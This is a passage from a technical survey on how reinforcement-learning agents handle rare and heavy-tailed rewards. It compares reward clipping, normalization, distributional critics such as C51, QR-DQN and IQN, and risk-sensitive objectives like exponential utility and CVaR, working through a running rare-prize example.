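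*Muesli* (2021), by Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, described an agent that clips advantages instead of rewards. The agent estimates each action's advantage with a learned model, divides it by a running standard deviation of sampled advantages, and clips the result to [−1, 1]. To form a target policy, it multiplies each action's probability under the old policy by the exponential of the clipped advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because of the clipping, at most 46% of the probability can shift between actions, however large the rewards are.

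On the games Beam Rider and Gravitar, the researchers multiplied the advantages by factors from 1/1,000 to 1,000. This barely affected learning with the clip, but without it performance fell quickly at factors of 100 or more. The test isolates robustness to units, but it covers only two games.

Muesli's clip also distorts the value of the rare prize less than DQN's does, because it comes after the averaging. An agent that chooses both options equally often has a baseline of 1.5, so the rare-prize option's estimated advantage is 0.5. Dividing that by a standard deviation of about 14 gives 0.035, which is far inside the clip's limits. But this depends on the value estimates being right, and Muesli trains its values under Pohlen and colleagues' square-root transform, with categorical bins. If the agent averages the bins before inverting the transform, the two options are already in the wrong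 order before the clip is applied.

For agents that learn only from their own recent experience, the largest study is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), by Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying groups of design choices at random, and compared what each choice achieved when the others in its group were well tuned. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two robots (HalfCheetah and Humanoid), helped slightly on two others, and significantly hurt performance on the fifth, Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues were not sure why, and suspected that it changes how fast the critic learns. Normalizing advantages within each small batch mattered little. (Language-model training later made a version of it central, normalizing within groups of answers.)

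Two common protections against outliers made performance worse in this study: the Huber loss, which did worse than the squared error on all five robots at every threshold, and clipping the critic's loss, as a popular implementation of PPO does. Gradient clipping gave a small improvement. These results are weak evidence about heavy-tailed rewards, because walking robots receive moderate rewards at nearly every step. They do show that robust losses hurt performance when there are no outliers, so a designer should have some evidence of outliers before adding a robust loss.

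### Stable training and the intended goal

Gradient norms, loss scales and tests with rescaled rewards measure whether an agent can learn, but not whether it learns what the designer wanted. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of that too.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent of van Hasselt and colleagues did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, yet it scored higher. The discount factor of 0.99 probably explains part of this, since it gives almost no weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. The Pop-Art agent optimized the discounted score more closely, but the clipped objective happened to produce a higher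 total score in this game.

Clipping often works well on Atari because game designers tend to reward many small successes. In the comparison by Schaul and colleagues, clipping gave the single-output agent a significantly higher mean score than any of the scaling methods. They attribute a good part of their ten-output agent's gain to its ability to choose between clipped and raw rewards in each episode. Bowling is an exception. Rainbow, a strong DQN variant with clipped rewards, scored 30 there, while a random agent scored 35. Pohlen and colleagues' agent scored 216 with raw rewards, compared with 161 for an average human, though its demonstrations may also have helped.

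The running example gives a sharper measure of each method than scores do. The measure is how large a prize with a 1 in 100 chance must be before an agent with unlimited data prefers it to a sure reward of 1. The correct threshold is 100.

| Method | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| Shifting and dividing (Pop-Art, return-based scaling) | 100 |
| Logarithmic bins averaged in original units (DreamerV3) | 100 |
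| Average of square-root values (Pohlen and colleagues) | about 1,070 |
| Average of symlog values | about $10^{30}$ |
| Rewards or TD errors clipped to [−1, 1], or asymmetric clipping | no prize is large enough |

The figures for the first and third rows assume a squared-error loss. The methods differ in whether the curve or clip acts on individual outcomes before the agent averages them, which changes the agent's attitude to risk, or on the averages, which does not. None of the Atari experiments tests this directly. A direct test would require a game in which the experimenters vary the probability of a reward while keeping its mean fixed.

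### Agents since 2025

Researchers still use several of these techniques and have not settled on one. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) introduced Simulus, a world-model agent that predicts rewards and returns by classifying them into bins. The tests covered Atari with limited data, simulated robot control, and the survival game Craftax. Removing components one at a time showed that classification significantly improved performance.

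Percentile-style return normalization is also still in use. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and assigns weights to the agent's imagined returns. Two of its three modes exclude zero-weight returns from the normalization statistics, while the third keeps them all. Whether to exclude these returns can matter as much as the formula for the divisor. If the excluded returns are mostly ordinary ones, large returns that made up 1% of the batch may make up more than 5% of what remains, and a percentile range would then start to scale them down.

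## Benchmark experiments: learning the distribution of returns

With clipping, normalizing or squashing, the critic usually still estimates one number per action, the average return. A distributional critic predicts the probability of each possible return. For the rare-prize option, an ordinary critic should learn the value 2, while a distributional critic should learn a 99% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of 200. DreamerV3's critic, with its logarithmic bins, is also distributional. Such critics became popular through a series of Atari agents from 2017 on. Those agents scored far higher than DQN, although they still chose the action with the highest average return, so predicting the distribution did not change their goal.

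### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write the return after action $a$ in state $s$ as a random variable $Z(s,a)$, whose average is $Q(s,a)$. It satisfies

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ the next state and $A'$ the next action. The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, though not the same value on every occasion. To compute the right-hand side, the agent takes the distribution of returns from the next state, multiplies every return by $\gamma$, which squeezes the distribution toward 0, and shifts the result by the reward. Over many experiences these results mix in proportion to how often each reward and next state occurs. Since a network can't store an arbitrary distribution, designers have to choose what to keep, and that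 choice determines what happens to extreme returns.

### Fixed bins

Bellemare and colleagues' agent, C51, uses a network that gives a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced returns, called bins, from −10 to 10 for every action. After each step, the agent picks the next action with the highest average return, multiplies each of that action's bin values by the discount factor, and adds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bin at 2 moves to 2.98. The agent then splits that bin's probability between the two nearest bins, with 55% going to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which keeps the average at 2.98. Any probability that moves beyond −10 or 10 goes to the nearest end bin. The network then learns to match these probabilities by minimizing the cross-entropy.

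The end bins clip returns much as DQN clips rewards. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range in trials on five games with DQN's clipped rewards, but returns can exceed it even when rewards are clipped. An agent that earns 1 on every tenth step forever has a discounted return of about 10.5, above the limit of 10. Without reward clipping, the critic records a prize of 200 as 10. The rare-prize option's average is then 0.1, so the agent won't prefer it to the steady option, however large the prize.

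A wider range corrects the average but distorts the distribution. With 51 bins from −200 to 200, the spacing is 8. The rare prize falls exactly on a bin, but the steady reward of 1 becomes a 12.5% chance of 8 and an 87.5% chance of 0. Its average is still 1, but its standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.6. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) found that fixed bins overestimate the variance of returns for this reason in a simulated chain of states. A wide range also magnifies small errors in the probabilities. Moving half a percentage point of probability from the bin at 0 to the bin at 200 adds 1 to the average, which is as much as the difference between the two options.

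### Learning the range

*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, July 2026) introduces DySEL, a method that learns the range of the bins during training. DySEL builds on HL-Gauss, a loss that trains a critic by classification but does not pass whole distributions from state to state. The HL-Gauss target is a single number, the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, spread over nearby bins as a narrow normal distribution. DySEL adds two terms to this loss. One penalizes a wide range. The other penalizes any part of the target that lies outside the range, with a weight that increases for as long as too much of the target lies outside.

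Both terms were necessary. Without the width penalty, the range grew without limit, because classification is trivially correct once all targets fall into one very wide bin. Removing the second penalty made the range too narrow on tasks where returns grew during training.

Chang and colleagues compared DySEL with a fixed range of −100 to 100 on 11 simulated control tasks, with 10 runs each and 128 bins. DySEL matched the fixed range on most tasks and did clearly better on several, especially those with a humanoid robot. They also gave the fixed-range critic the range that DySEL had reached by the end of training. This helped on two of four tasks, but did not bring the same benefit on the other two, where the range had grown gradually. A range that suits the final policy can be too coarse for an early one.

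These tasks have a maximum return of 1,000 and no rare prizes. The formula suggests that DySEL would adapt poorly to a sudden outlier. If the range is −10 to 10 and a target of 200 arrives, practically all of the target lies outside the range and would still lie outside if the range extended to 11, so the gradient of the penalty is almost zero. The learned ranges were also nearly symmetric around 0, which wastes half the bins if all returns are positive.

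### Learned quantiles

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned the representation around. Their agent, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It predicts $N = 200$ returns $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, each with probability 1/200, so nobody has to choose a range. Each $\theta_i$ estimates the quantile at level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/2N$, the return that a fraction $\tau_i$ of outcomes fall below. In its simplest form, the update for an observed target $y$ (the reward plus a discounted return drawn from the next state's prediction) is

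$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbb{1}\{y < \theta_i\}\big)$$

where the indicator is 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At level 0.9, a target above the estimate raises it by $0.9\eta$ and a target below lowers it by $0.1\eta$. The two balance when nine targets in ten lie below.

The top two quantile levels are 0.9925 and 0.9975. For the rare-prize option, 99% of outcomes are 0, so 198 of the estimates settle at 0 and two at 200, and their average is exactly 2. But if the prize is 2,000 once in 1,000 tries, 99.9% of outcomes are 0, so even the top estimate is 0, and so is the average. The critic can also overestimate the average, because it in effect rounds the prize's probability to a multiple of 1/200.

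| Option | True average | 51 bins from −10 to 10 | 200 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 once in 100 tries | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 600 once in 300 tries | 2 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 2,000 once in 1,000 tries | 2 | 0.01 | 0 |

Rare prizes can also disappear from the critic's estimates over several steps. Suppose one path in ten leads to the rare-prize option and the others lead to nothing. The critic represents the prize correctly at the end of the path, but before the fork the prize's probability is 1 in 1,000, so the estimate there is 0 instead of 0.2. Rowland and colleagues proved a general result that underlies such errors. Within a wide class of statistics, repeated Bellman updates can learn only moments, such as the mean and variance, exactly, which rules out quantiles.

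A smooth heavy tail causes much less trouble. For the Pareto reward with tail index 1.5 and mean 2, the top quantile is about 36, so the critic represents nothing above that. The average of the 200 quantiles is still 1.84, only 8% too low. This fits Do and Nguyen's point that, in bandits, a rare prize with no moderately large rewards below it can be harder to handle than a power law.

### What the quantile loss does to large errors

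The update above depends only on whether the target lies above or below the estimate. QR-DQN's best version uses a smoother rule, the quantile Huber loss. For an error $u = y - \theta_i$ it is

$$\rho^\kappa_{\tau}(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u<0\}\big|\;\ell_\kappa(u), \qquad \kappa = 1$$

where $\ell_\kappa$ is the Huber loss with threshold $\kappa$, so a surprise of 200 moves the estimates no further than a surprise of 2.

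The same threshold reduced the rare-prize option's value to 0.01 with a single value output. It does little harm with 200 quantiles, because the top two estimates still rise to nearly 200 and the average settles at about 2.03. When the prize is 2,000 once in 1,000 tries, the average settles at 0.006, and a prize of two million would give the same average.

This robustness makes learning slow. With a learning rate of 0.1, one prize raises an ordinary critic's estimate from 0 to 20, but raises the average of the 200 quantiles by only about 0.05. The ordinary critic's jump is too large, but the quantile critic needs roughly 200,000 tries before it estimates a higher value for the rare-prize option than for the steady one. A deep network learns at a different pace because its estimates share weights and its optimizer rescales the steps. Even so, with this loss, increasing a prize that is already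 far above the current estimate does not speed up learning.

Expectiles offer a different compromise, and they relate to the mean as quantiles relate to the median. The middle expectile is the mean, so the critic can't miss it as it can miss a rare quantile. But expectiles are learned with a squared error, which doesn't limit the effect of outliers, and Rowland and colleagues define them only for returns with finite variance. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), a recent network learns quantiles and expectiles together.

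### Quantiles at random levels

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed QR-DQN's fixed quantile levels. Its network, IQN, takes a level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. Each update draws new levels at random, so training sometimes includes levels such as 0.9995 that QR-DQN never uses.

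IQN can also miss the rare prize when choosing an action, because it compares actions by averaging their quantiles at 32 random levels. Even if the network has learned the rare-prize option perfectly, all 32 levels fall below 0.99 with probability $0.99^{32}$, or 72%. The average is then 0, and the agent picks the steady option. Otherwise the average is at least 6.25, and the agent picks the rare prize. The estimate is right on average, but the agent makes the better choice only 28% of the time. Averaging over more levels would fix this. Dabney and colleagues found informally that Atari scores hardly depended on the number of levels, which is plausible for returns without rare extremes.

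### Atari scores

The IQN paper compares these agents on 57 games. It reports scores as percentages of a human baseline, using each agent's best evaluation during training.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 2 |

IQN changed only the critic and came close to Rainbow, which combines C51's critic with several other improvements. The original QR-DQN paper reported higher scores for its agent, a mean of 915% and a median of 211%, and the difference gives an idea of how much such results vary. C51 overtook a fully trained DQN on 45 games after a quarter of the usual training.

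The mean score across games can depend on a single outlier. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, but they had let some episodes of the game Atlantis run past the standard 30-minute limit, which gave an Atlantis score of 22,824%. Enforcing the limit lowered that score to 5,199% and the mean to 701%.

C51 and QR-DQN kept the original DQN's training procedure, including its clipped rewards. Bellemare and colleagues point to C51's strong results in Venture and Private Eye, where rewards are sparse, as a sign that learning the distribution of returns helps the agent learn from rare events. But after clipping, each of those events was worth at most 1. The scores are therefore good evidence that distributional critics improve play, but little evidence of how they handle very large rewards.

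### Which distances need finite moments

Convergence proofs need a distance between two return distributions that every update reduces by a constant factor. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance of order $p$,

$$W_p = \Big(\mathbb{E}_u\big[\,|q_F(u) - q_G(u)|^p\,\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $q_F(u)$ and $q_G(u)$ are the quantiles of the two distributions at level $u$, and the average runs over all levels from 0 to 1. The distance measures how far apart the returns are, and discounting brings them closer by the factor $\gamma$. Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any one event, has no such property. A sure return of 0 and a sure return of 1 are at total variation 1, and after discounting they are 0 and 0.99, still at total variation 1. Bellemare and colleagues note that updates do not reliably shrink the KL divergence or the Kolmogorov distance (the largest gap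 between cumulative probabilities) either.

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between two distributions is guaranteed to be finite only if both have finite moments of order $p$. Between the Pareto reward with tail index 1.5 and any bounded distribution, $W_1$ is finite but $W_2$ is infinite, so a proof that relies on $W_2$ does not cover that case. The Cramér distance, which integrates the squared difference between cumulative distribution functions, is finite between a Pareto distribution and a bounded one for any tail index above 0.5. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues linked methods like C51 to this distance and proved that a version trained on samples converges.

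QR-DQN's guarantee uses $W_\infty$, the largest gap between two quantile functions. This distance is infinite between a bounded and an unbounded return, but it is always finite between two quantile critics because they store only finite numbers. For a fixed policy, the updates therefore converge even if the mean reward is infinite. The critic then gives a finite average that depends on the number of quantiles, much as a truncated mean depends on its threshold.

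These guarantees hold for a fixed policy. When the agent also improves its policy, the means still converge, but Bellemare and colleagues prove that the distributions may not. If two actions have the same mean return but different spreads, the agent may keep switching between them, so the predicted distribution keeps changing too.

### How much data quantiles need

*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, July 2026) analyzes the accuracy of quantile critics for a fixed policy. With $m$ quantiles and $n$ simulated samples of every state and action, the largest error in any quantile is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The error grows with $m$ because fewer samples lie beyond the outermost quantiles. With 200 quantiles and 10,000 samples of a reward, about 25 samples lie above the top quantile.

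To register a prize that comes once in 1,000 tries, a critic needs more than 500 quantiles. By this formula, it also needs 2.5 times as much data as a critic with 200 quantiles for the same guarantee. However, Cheng and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 with a continuous density. Rescaling can bring the rare prize into that range, but it still lacks a continuous density because its quantiles jump from 0 to the full prize. Heavy-tailed rewards also violate these assumptions, so applying the square-root rate to them would require a new proof.

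### Why distributional critics help

These agents choose actions by their average predicted return, so it is surprising that predicting the rest of the distribution helps. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the experimental evidence for a benefit came almost entirely from deep networks, and that any benefit in simpler tasks was unclear. This suggests looking for an explanation in how networks learn.

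One explanation is that optimization is easier. *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (Sun, Jiang and Kong, 2022) compares a cross-entropy loss like C51's with the squared error for a model with linear features. Unlike the squared error, the cross-entropy has a bounded gradient, as it does with DreamerV3's bins. The paper's experiments with deep agents also showed smaller gradients. The theory assumes that all returns lie within the bins, so it does not show that the agent learns the right value for an outlier beyond them.

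HL-Gauss provides a sharper test of whether a critic benefits from learning the distribution of returns, because it keeps the bins and the cross-entropy but passes only an average from one state to the next. Chang and colleagues credit *Stop Regressing*, by Farebrother and colleagues (2024), with bringing this loss to reinforcement learning and showing that it scales better. If so, a critic can get much of the benefit without learning each action's full distribution of returns. In Chang and colleagues' own tests, however, classification did no better than the ordinary squared-error critic, or did worse, on two of the 11 tasks.

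*Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) derived a distributional algorithm with a different loss and concluded that a better-behaved loss cannot by itself explain C51's performance.

Another possibility is that the many extra predictions help the network learn useful features. Dabney and colleagues tested this with IQN on six games. They expected IQN to do about as well as DQN when it used a single random quantile level per update, which gives it as many loss terms as DQN. It learned more slowly than with more levels, but its later scores were about three times DQN's. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the network still has to learn quantiles at every level over many updates.

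Quantiles may also estimate the average better. Cheng and colleagues cite later work by Rowland and others showing that quantile learning can estimate expected returns better than ordinary TD learning, by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Robust mean estimators also accept bias to reduce variance, and that bias can be large, as with the missed prize of 2,000.

Better knowledge of risk is the least supported explanation of the standard agents' scores, because those agents don't use it to choose actions. When IQN did use it, by acting on pessimistic averages such as CVaR instead of the plain average, it did much better on two of six games. But the more cautious of the two pessimistic versions lost some performance on two others, and a risk-seeking version did significantly worse on three. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which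 in many games brings more reward.

The evidence suggests that predicting the distribution of returns more likely helps by making learning easier than by giving the agent knowledge of risk, but no single mechanism has been established. The limit on gradients is the possible mechanism most relevant to heavy-tailed rewards, and the Atari experiments hardly tested it because they clipped rewards.

### Exploring by predicted spread

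A predicted distribution can also guide exploration. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds a bonus for actions whose predicted returns vary widely. This spread reflects both uncertainty from lack of data, which disappears as the agent learns, and randomness in the environment, which remains. A constant bonus therefore keeps drawing the agent to noisy actions long after it has learned that they are bad.

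They showed this with a ten-armed bandit in which the best arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and all the others had 5. With a constant multiple of the standard deviation as the bonus, the agent kept favoring the noisy arms. The remedy is a multiplier that shrinks over time. At step $t$ the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}\;\sigma_+, \qquad \sigma_+^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=N/2}^{N}\left(\theta_i - \theta_{N/2}\right)^2$$

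The spread $\sigma_+$ counts only quantiles above the median, so an action earns a bonus for possible gains and not for possible losses.

Suppose the rare prize is only 50. Its option then averages 0.5, so the steady option is better. With 200 quantiles, $\sigma_+$ is about 3.5 for the rare prize and 0 for the steady option. A constant multiplier of 1 makes the agent choose the rare prize forever. With the shrinking multiplier and $c = 1$, the agent switches to the steady option after about 280 steps. At $c = 50$, the value used for Atari, the switch takes about 1.8 million steps.

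Mavrin and colleagues ran a second bandit experiment, with log-normal rewards, to show the advantage of using the upper tail, and they report that it did. This is puzzling given the published design, because the best arm has its long tail on the side of losses and the other arms have theirs on the side of gains. Using $\sigma_+$ should therefore steer the agent toward the wrong arms, while the full standard deviation, which is the same for every arm, should favor none. Either the paper mixes up the arms in its description or something else explains the result.

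The method replaced random exploration in QR-DQN on 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames each. Cumulative reward rose by 483% on average, and the agent beat QR-DQN on 12 of 14 games that are hard to explore. This average gives great weight to games where the baseline scored almost nothing, but the median human-normalized score also improved. In Venture, one of the largest successes, a constant multiplier made performance much worse. *Pitfall of Optimism* (2023) also reports a bias from constant optimism, and proposes randomly varying the agent's attitude to risk.

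Neither the bandit nor the Atari experiments test the case where the agent has not yet seen the prize. After a run of tries without one, the predicted returns of the rare-prize option are all close to 0, and so is its bonus. The multiplier depends on the total number of steps, not on how often the agent has tried that option, so the bonus does not grow while the agent ignores the option, as it would under an upper confidence bound. A bonus based on predicted spread helps an agent return to an option that has already produced a large prize, but gives it little reason to keep trying one that has yielded nothing.

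## Theory and simulation: objectives that give special weight to extreme outcomes

Nearly all the agents discussed so far try to maximize the average return. Some, such as ε-greedy agents, avoid risk anyway, but only as a side effect of how they learn. A designer can also change the objective to give extra weight to disasters or to rare successes. One reason is that the average can be far from what a single agent will experience, especially when gains and losses compound.

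### When the average misleads

Suppose a stake grows by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and shrinks by 40% if it lands tails. Each round multiplies the stake by 1.05 on average, so after 100 rounds the average stake is about 131 times the starting stake. A typical run has 50 heads and 50 tails, which leaves $1.5^{50} \times 0.6^{50} = 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5% of the starting stake. Only 14% of runs end with a gain. Half of the average comes from runs with at least 72 heads, which are about one in 160,000 runs.

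*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to show how maximizing an average can fail. The agent starts with 100 points and chooses a fraction $f$ of its wealth to stake each round. Its expected wealth after $T$ rounds is $100\,(1+0.05f)^T$, which is highest at $f=1$. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by $(1+0.5f)(1-0.4f)$, so typical wealth grows only if $f$ is below $1/2$. It grows fastest at $f=1/4$, typically reaching 1.86 times its starting value after 100 rounds. Agents trained with PPO lost less than an agent that always stakes everything, but still ended below 100 points.

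A reward process is ergodic if the average over time in one long run equals the average over many runs at one moment. The coin game is not ergodic. A fund that pools millions of independent stakes can reasonably rely on the average over many runs, but an agent with a single stake can't.

Baumann and colleagues also give the example of a delivery robot. Its short route earns about 89 points per trip but carries a 1% risk of destruction, while its safe route earns 80. The short route has the higher expected total only over a short horizon. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route's expected total is higher. Baumann and colleagues treat this as another case where the average misleads, but it differs from the coin game, where a longer horizon increases the expected advantage of staking everything.

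They review three remedies, all of which produced better policies in the coin game:

- The agent learns a transformation $h$ from data on how the size of rewards depends on accumulated wealth, and then trains on the changes in $h$. For compounding rewards the right $h$ is the logarithm. The method needs a whole run of returns before it can fit the transformation.
- The agent maximizes a mixture of the usual objective and the growth rate along a single run, which it estimates with a geometric mean over a sliding window. So far this works only with discrete actions, and it adds two settings to tune.
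- The agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode and learns from the whole sequence.

The third remedy is odd because staking everything maximizes average final wealth at any episode length. Baumann and colleagues explain that runs with exceptional growth become so rare that what an agent sees resembles the typical result. The remedy therefore seems to rely on the agent missing the rare runs that make up much of the average, which is what goes wrong in other problems. The researchers have tried these methods only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. Nobody has yet measured how far standard benchmarks depart from ergodicity.

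None of this applies to the choice between the steady option and the rare prize, because those rewards add up instead of multiplying. A long run of the rare-prize option does average 2 per try, so taking logarithms would make the agent pick the worse option, as happened with critics that average squashed returns. It's worth checking whether rewards compound before abandoning the average.

### Exponential utility

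Exponential utility, an old measure from economics, expresses an attitude to risk with a single number $\beta$:

$$U_\beta(G) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]$$

For small $\beta$, this utility is approximately the mean return plus $\beta/2$ times the variance of the return. The agent is risk-averse when $\beta$ is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive. A sure return of 1 has utility 1 for every $\beta$.

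With a positive $\beta$, any heavy-tailed gain has infinite utility, because its tail falls more slowly than every exponential and the average of $e^{\beta G}$ diverges however small $\beta$ is. The agent therefore cannot rank heavy-tailed gains, including lognormal ones, against one another. With a negative $\beta$, the agent is risk-averse, and heavy-tailed losses have a utility of minus infinity for the same reason. But heavy-tailed gains leave the utility finite if returns are never negative, even when the mean is infinite, because $e^{\beta G}$ then lies between 0 and 1.

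A finite sample always gives a finite estimate, which can hide the problem. If the largest of $n$ returns dominates the sum, the estimate is about that return minus $(\log n)/\beta$, so the agent in effect ranks options by their largest sampled return.

The rare-prize option has a utility of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{200\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta = -0.01$ the utility is 0.87, so the agent picks the steady option. It switches to the rare prize once $\beta$ rises above about −0.008, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the prize's utility is 154. If $\beta$ is below about −0.01, no prize is large enough to make the agent switch, because $e^{\beta G}$ cannot fall below 0. These thresholds depend on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying $\beta$ by 10.

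### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst fraction $q$ of cases. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of outcomes fall below, then

$$\text{CVaR}_q(G) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q F^{-1}(u)\,du = \max_v \left\{ v - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v-G)_+\right] \right\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $v$ is the quantile $F^{-1}(q)$, called the value at risk (VaR). At $q=1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

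CVaR with $q$ below 1 leaves out the best outcomes, so heavy-tailed gains cannot make it infinite. But it averages the worst outcomes, so it is finite only if the tail of losses has a finite mean. For Pareto losses with tail index $a$ above 1, the average loss beyond any threshold is $a/(a-1)$ times that threshold, which is 3 times the threshold at an index of 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1. At an index of 1 or less, CVaR is minus infinity for every $q$, so it cannot rank policies with such losses.

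For a single choice at $q = 5\%$, the steady option has a CVaR of 1 and the rare-prize option has a CVaR of 0. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because the worst 5% of outcomes contain no prizes. The rare-prize option has the higher CVaR only if $q$ exceeds 99.5%.

The answer changes if the return is the total over a long episode. An agent that takes the rare-prize option 1,000 times averages about 830 in the worst 5% of episodes, less than the steady option's 1,000. If it takes that option 2,000 times, it averages about 2,300 in the worst 5%, more than the steady option's 2,000. An agent that applies CVaR separately at each step picks the steady option in both cases. Moghimi and Ku (2025) warn in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that this shortcut, which many agents with distributional critics use, may not optimize the risk of the whole episode. An agent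 that does optimize whole-episode risk adjusts its caution to what has happened so far, becoming more careful after good luck.

### Why CVaR training wastes data and can stall

The standard way to train a policy for CVaR is to run $N$ episodes, keep the worst $qN$ and discard the rest. If $\hat v$ is the $q$-quantile of the returns in the batch, the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le \hat v}(G_i - \hat v)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

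At $q=5\%$, the agent learns from only 20 episodes in a batch of 400. None of the weights $G_i - \hat v$ is positive, so the update discourages what the agent did in its worst episodes but never directly reinforces what worked.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls the second problem blindness to success. In its Guarded Maze, reaching the goal gives 16 points and each step subtracts one, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the best average return, and the longer path around the guard has the best CVaR. But early in training, the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent met the guard or never reached the goal. Episodes on the long path are never among them, so the optimizer never trains on the strategy it is meant to find.

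Training can even stop entirely. Suppose a fraction $b$ of episodes, larger than $q$, all have the same lowest return. Each episode then either lies above the quantile, and the agent discards it, or equals the quantile and gets a weight of zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping this state within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(b-q)^2}$$

With $b = 25\%$, $q = 5\%$ and batches of 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. In one run on the maze, 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and had identical returns.

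The running example shows the same failure. A policy that chooses each option half the time gets 0 in 49.5% of tries, so the gradient at $q=5\%$ is zero. The agent therefore keeps choosing the rare prize half the time, even though CVaR is clearly higher for the steady option.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts training with $q=1$, so that the agent learns from all its episodes, and gradually lowers $q$. Meanwhile, a sampler learns to choose difficult conditions more often, such as mazes with a guard. Frank and colleagues similarly oversampled rare network failures, and both methods require control over the environment. CeSoR learned faster than the standard method and reached higher average and tail returns in maze, driving and server-allocation tasks.

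Moghimi and Ku change the objective instead. They allow any weighting of quantiles in which worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. One such weighting mixes the mean with CVaR, so every outcome has some weight. In the running example, an agent with this objective picks the rare prize if the mean makes up more than half of the mixture.

### Capping returns and paying for progress

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, object that a gradual start can leave the agent stuck near the policy with the best average, if that policy is very different from the cautious one. They keep every episode, replace any return above a cap $C$ with $C$, and maximize the ordinary average of the result. If $C$ equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy $\pi^*$, the two problems have the same solution. The proof splits the capped average at the quantile $q$:

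$$\mathbb{E}[\min(G,C)] = \int_0^q \min(F^{-1}(u),C)\,du + \int_q^1 \min(F^{-1}(u),C)\,du$$

The first part is at most $q$ times the policy's CVaR, and so at most $q$ times the best possible CVaR. The second part is at most $(1-q)C$. The policy $\pi^*$ reaches both bounds, so any policy that maximizes the capped average must also reach both and therefore have the best CVaR.

In the running example the correct cap is 1, which has the same effect as DQN's reward clipping, so the gradient points firmly toward the steady option. This result is intended here, though it was an unwanted side effect of stabilizing Atari agents.

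The correct cap isn't known in advance, so Mead and colleagues move it a small step toward the current policy's VaR after each update. This alone could bring the stall back, because if the current VaR is 0 and no return is negative, the cap falls to 0 and all returns become equal. They therefore set a minimum cap slightly above what a very cautious policy, such as one that never bets, achieves. Any policy's CVaR is a safe minimum, but the margin above it is a guess.

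Mead and colleagues' tests include a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and places six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time yields 268 tokens on average but leaves the agent with nothing in 74% of games. A good CVaR policy has to come out ahead even in bad games. They report that capping consistently outperformed the standard methods in this game, a driving task and versions of the Guarded Maze.

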